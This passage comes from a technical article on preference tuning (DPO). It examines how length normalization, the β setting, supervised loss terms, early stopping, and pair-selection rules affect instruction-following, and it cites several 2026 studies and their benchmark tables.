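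Normalization also weakens the effect of β, as *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) points out. For 400-token responses, a normalized loss with β = 2 gives the summed log-ratio a weight of 0.005. That paper added normalization to its own variant of DPO and found significantly worse results on MT-Bench and Arena-Hard. In *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026), plain length-normalized DPO scored 0.4 to 1.6 points below standard DPO on AlpacaEval for three models. *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* (2026) cites a more favorable result from SimPO, a method that normalizes by length and drops the reference model. Normalization improved SimPO's length-adjusted win rates.

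Developers can also penalize length directly, as the Ling team at Ant Group did in *Every FLOP Counts* (2025). Length-regularized DPO shortened the model's answers but didn't improve overall performance, and standard DPO did better, particularly in mathematics and coding. The team suspects that the penalty discouraged the long solutions that hard problems need. The paper gives no scores for this comparison, but the explanation is plausible and applies to instruction-following too. A general length penalty doesn't depend on the prompt, so it would help with the one-word tomato question but hurt when a user asks for at least 800 words.

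The team had more success with new pairs. Its DPO models had trouble with formatting instructions, so it added a training stage with pairs of responses that contained the same reasoning and differed only in formatting. It also computed the loss only on the formatting, to avoid training the model away from sound reasoning in the rejected responses. The average score on seven benchmarks with formatting requirements rose from 64.6 to 66.7. These benchmarks score answers to exam and mathematics questions, so they measure compliance only indirectly.

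### A larger β

A larger β is supposed to keep the model closer to the reference model. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, shows that the relationship is less simple, because β also multiplies the gradient. If Δ is the difference between the two log-ratios, the slope of the loss is

```
∂L/∂Δ = −β · σ(−β·Δ)
```

With a very small β, the updates are so weak that the model barely moves. Suppose training effectively stops when the slope's size falls below some threshold τ. Setting the two equal gives the final difference:

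```
Δ* = (1/β) · log( β/τ − 1 )
```

The effect is largest when β is about 4.6τ and shrinks on either side. Kruzhilov tested this on Qwen3-4B with plain gradient descent, measuring distance from the reference model as KL divergence per token. The distance was 0.83 at β = 0.002 and 0.54 at β = 0.01, while much smaller values of β left the model almost unchanged. Adaptive optimizers, which most developers use, partly hide the effect.

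Commonly used values of β are above the peak, so raising β should still restrain the model. With the threshold of about 0.0006 estimated from those runs, the formula gives a difference of 51 at β = 0.1 and 13 at β = 0.5.

In the two-feature example, the styled data's solution is (2/β)(0, 1), so raising β shrinks the weight on style but still gives compliance none. At β = 0.5, tuning divides the odds of a plain reply by e^4, or about 55, when the prompt forbids the style. A model that obeyed such prompts 999 times in 1,000 before tuning would still obey them about 95 percent of the time afterward, far more often than at β = 0.1. But the push toward warmth on ordinary prompts shrinks by the same factor as the style weight.

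A developer comparing values of β can't rely on the loss to choose between them. Kruzhilov found runs with nearly identical loss curves whose distances from the reference model differed several-fold.

### Keeping the chosen response likely

Since DPO can widen the margin while making the chosen response less likely, some developers add a term that rewards a high probability for that response:

```
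L_total = L + λ · ( −log π_θ(y_c|x) / |y_c| )
```

Here |y_c| is the chosen response's length in tokens and λ sets the strength of the term, which is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses. With styled data, those responses all have the style, so the term trains the model to imitate it and does nothing to protect the plain reply. The term may still prevent exaggeration, because imitation gives the model a target to match, which DPO lacks. It might therefore have restrained the model that went from three bold sections to 81.

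Adding a supervised term to DPO can raise or lower general quality. In *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, it raised Llama 3.1 8B's AlpacaEval win rate from 91.7 to 93.5 percent but lowered OLMo 7B's from 79.6 to 66.5 percent.

*The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (Yuan, 2026) combined this term with length normalization and measured performance on tasks that require an exact format. In most of the 549 training pairs, the preferred response was a long analysis of a company filing, and the rejected response was a shorter version without its numbers and dates. The rest trained the model to call the right tool. The table shows average accuracy over eight runs with Qwen3.5-4B.

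| Task | Before DPO | After DPO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extract three fields from a filing | 97.5% | 97.0% |
| Write a tool call | 98.8% | 95.2% |
| Reply with one of five labels | 93.8% | 63.6% |

By the end of training, the model gave the wrong label 26 percent of the time and an invalid answer 11 percent of the time on the labeling task. Invalid answers were most common midway through training, when the model was inventing labels such as "TOTAL_REVENUES_2023_Q2". Although the task resembles the tomato question, the model didn't fail by writing essays, so this looks more like damage to a skill than a long-winded style taking over.

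The chosen responses stayed about as likely as before, and at least 96 percent of the margin came from making the rejected ones less likely. Yuan didn't train a version without the extra term, so the term may have helped or hurt. Still, normalizing for length and keeping the chosen responses from becoming less likely were not enough to protect a task whose answers are single labels.

Another option is a loss that limits the influence of the rejected response. The one proposed in *Rethinking DPO* beat standard DPO on IFEval at every setting tried with a half-billion-parameter Qwen model.

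The choice of loss generally seems to matter less for instruction-following than the data. *Less Data, Better Alignment* (2026) compared several methods on IFEval, with four runs each. The untuned model scored 52.7, and DPO raised that to 54.9. KTO, SimPO and ORPO, which combines imitation with a preference term, all scored between 54.0 and 54.3. The paper's own method, which curates the data using agreement among several evaluators, reached 57.3. An earlier comparison, *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, also found that better preference data helped more than a better algorithm.

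### Stopping earlier

In the two-feature example, stopping early on the styled data leaves both weights smaller, but the style weight is still larger than the compliance weight. If training stops when style contributes 1 to the margin instead of 2, compliance contributes about 0.46 instead of 0.8. With β = 0.1, the odds of a plain reply to a prompt that forbids the style then fall by a factor of about 220, compared with about 160,000 for the longer run. A model that initially respected 999 limits in 1,000 would still respect about 82 percent of them after the shorter run.

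Early stopping is similarly limited in real training runs. Wang and colleagues saved their corrections-only model after both 60 and 100 steps.

| | Untuned | 60 steps | 100 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IFEval | 87.2 | 88.5 | 87.4 |
| IFBench | 33.6 | 36.2 | 34.4 |
| Multi-IF, third turn | 69.5 | 66.7 | 66.1 |

The earlier checkpoint was somewhat better on the two single-turn tests, but nearly all the damage on the third turn had already happened. In Yuan's experiment, accuracy on the labeling task had dropped by 8.6 points after only 20 of 180 steps. (Those runs had no warm-up period, in which the learning rate rises gradually, so the abrupt start may have caused some of the early loss.)

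Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, warn that validation loss is an unreliable guide to when to stop training, because it is only a loose proxy for the quality of the model's output. For styled data, testing the model on prompts that forbid the style is a better guide. When the data includes ties, stopping too soon is also a risk, because compliance with instructions overtakes style only later in training.

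Barla and colleagues instead train several models on separate parts of the data and favor responses to which all of them assign high probability. This improved on DPO for models with 7 to 34 billion parameters. The method guards against quirks that only some of the models learn, so it probably wouldn't help with a style that appears throughout the data.

### The model's own answers and a supervised step

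Kim et al. and Wang et al. built their pairs from the tuned model's own answers. This prevents the model from using authorship as a shortcut to distinguish chosen from rejected responses, but the rule that selects the chosen response can introduce another shortcut.

Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *One Byte, One Token*, describe a case where preference tuning weakened instruction-following. They converted Qwen3.8, a 27-billion-parameter model, to read and write text one byte at a time, then tried to stop it from repeating itself. They sampled 61,600 responses from the model and made 4,460 pairs, each with a clean response marked as chosen and a repetitive one marked as rejected. Their version of DPO already normalized for length and included a term to keep the chosen response likely.

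| | Before DPO | DPO alone | Supervised step, then DPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score on 300 grade-school mathematics problems | 97.7% | 80.7% | 92.7% |

DPO alone reduced the share of bad responses from 11.9 to 7.7 percent, but the mathematics score fell by 17 points and the average output became three times as long. In their next attempt, Zhang and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on its own shortest correct answers, which recovered most of the lost points.

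These scores measure reasoning, not instruction-following. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the supervised step, because the second run used 7,004 pairs and 219 steps, while the first used 4,460 pairs and 140 steps. A supervised step could plausibly help by making short, correct answers likely before DPO begins. DPO would then have less to change and would measure drift from a better starting point, though the pairs would still reward the same things.

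The safety of such a step also depends on its data. In the team's pilot experiments on shortening a model's reasoning, training on the model's own current answers left accuracy unchanged, while four recipes that used text from other sources lowered it by 5 to 14 points. Even answers from one training stage earlier counted as text from another source.

A third round of DPO cut the share of bad responses to 0.2 percent, but mostly because the model had nearly stopped reasoning. Of the 252 answers that included any reasoning, 211 had fewer than 60 characters of it. Zhang and colleagues traced this to their selection rule, which took the shortest clean response as chosen and so favored responses that skipped the reasoning. They kept the loss and changed the rule. The chosen response must now have at least a quarter as much reasoning as the rejected one, in the same language, and the two should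 be as close as possible in total length. This is meant to leave repetition as the only systematic difference between them.
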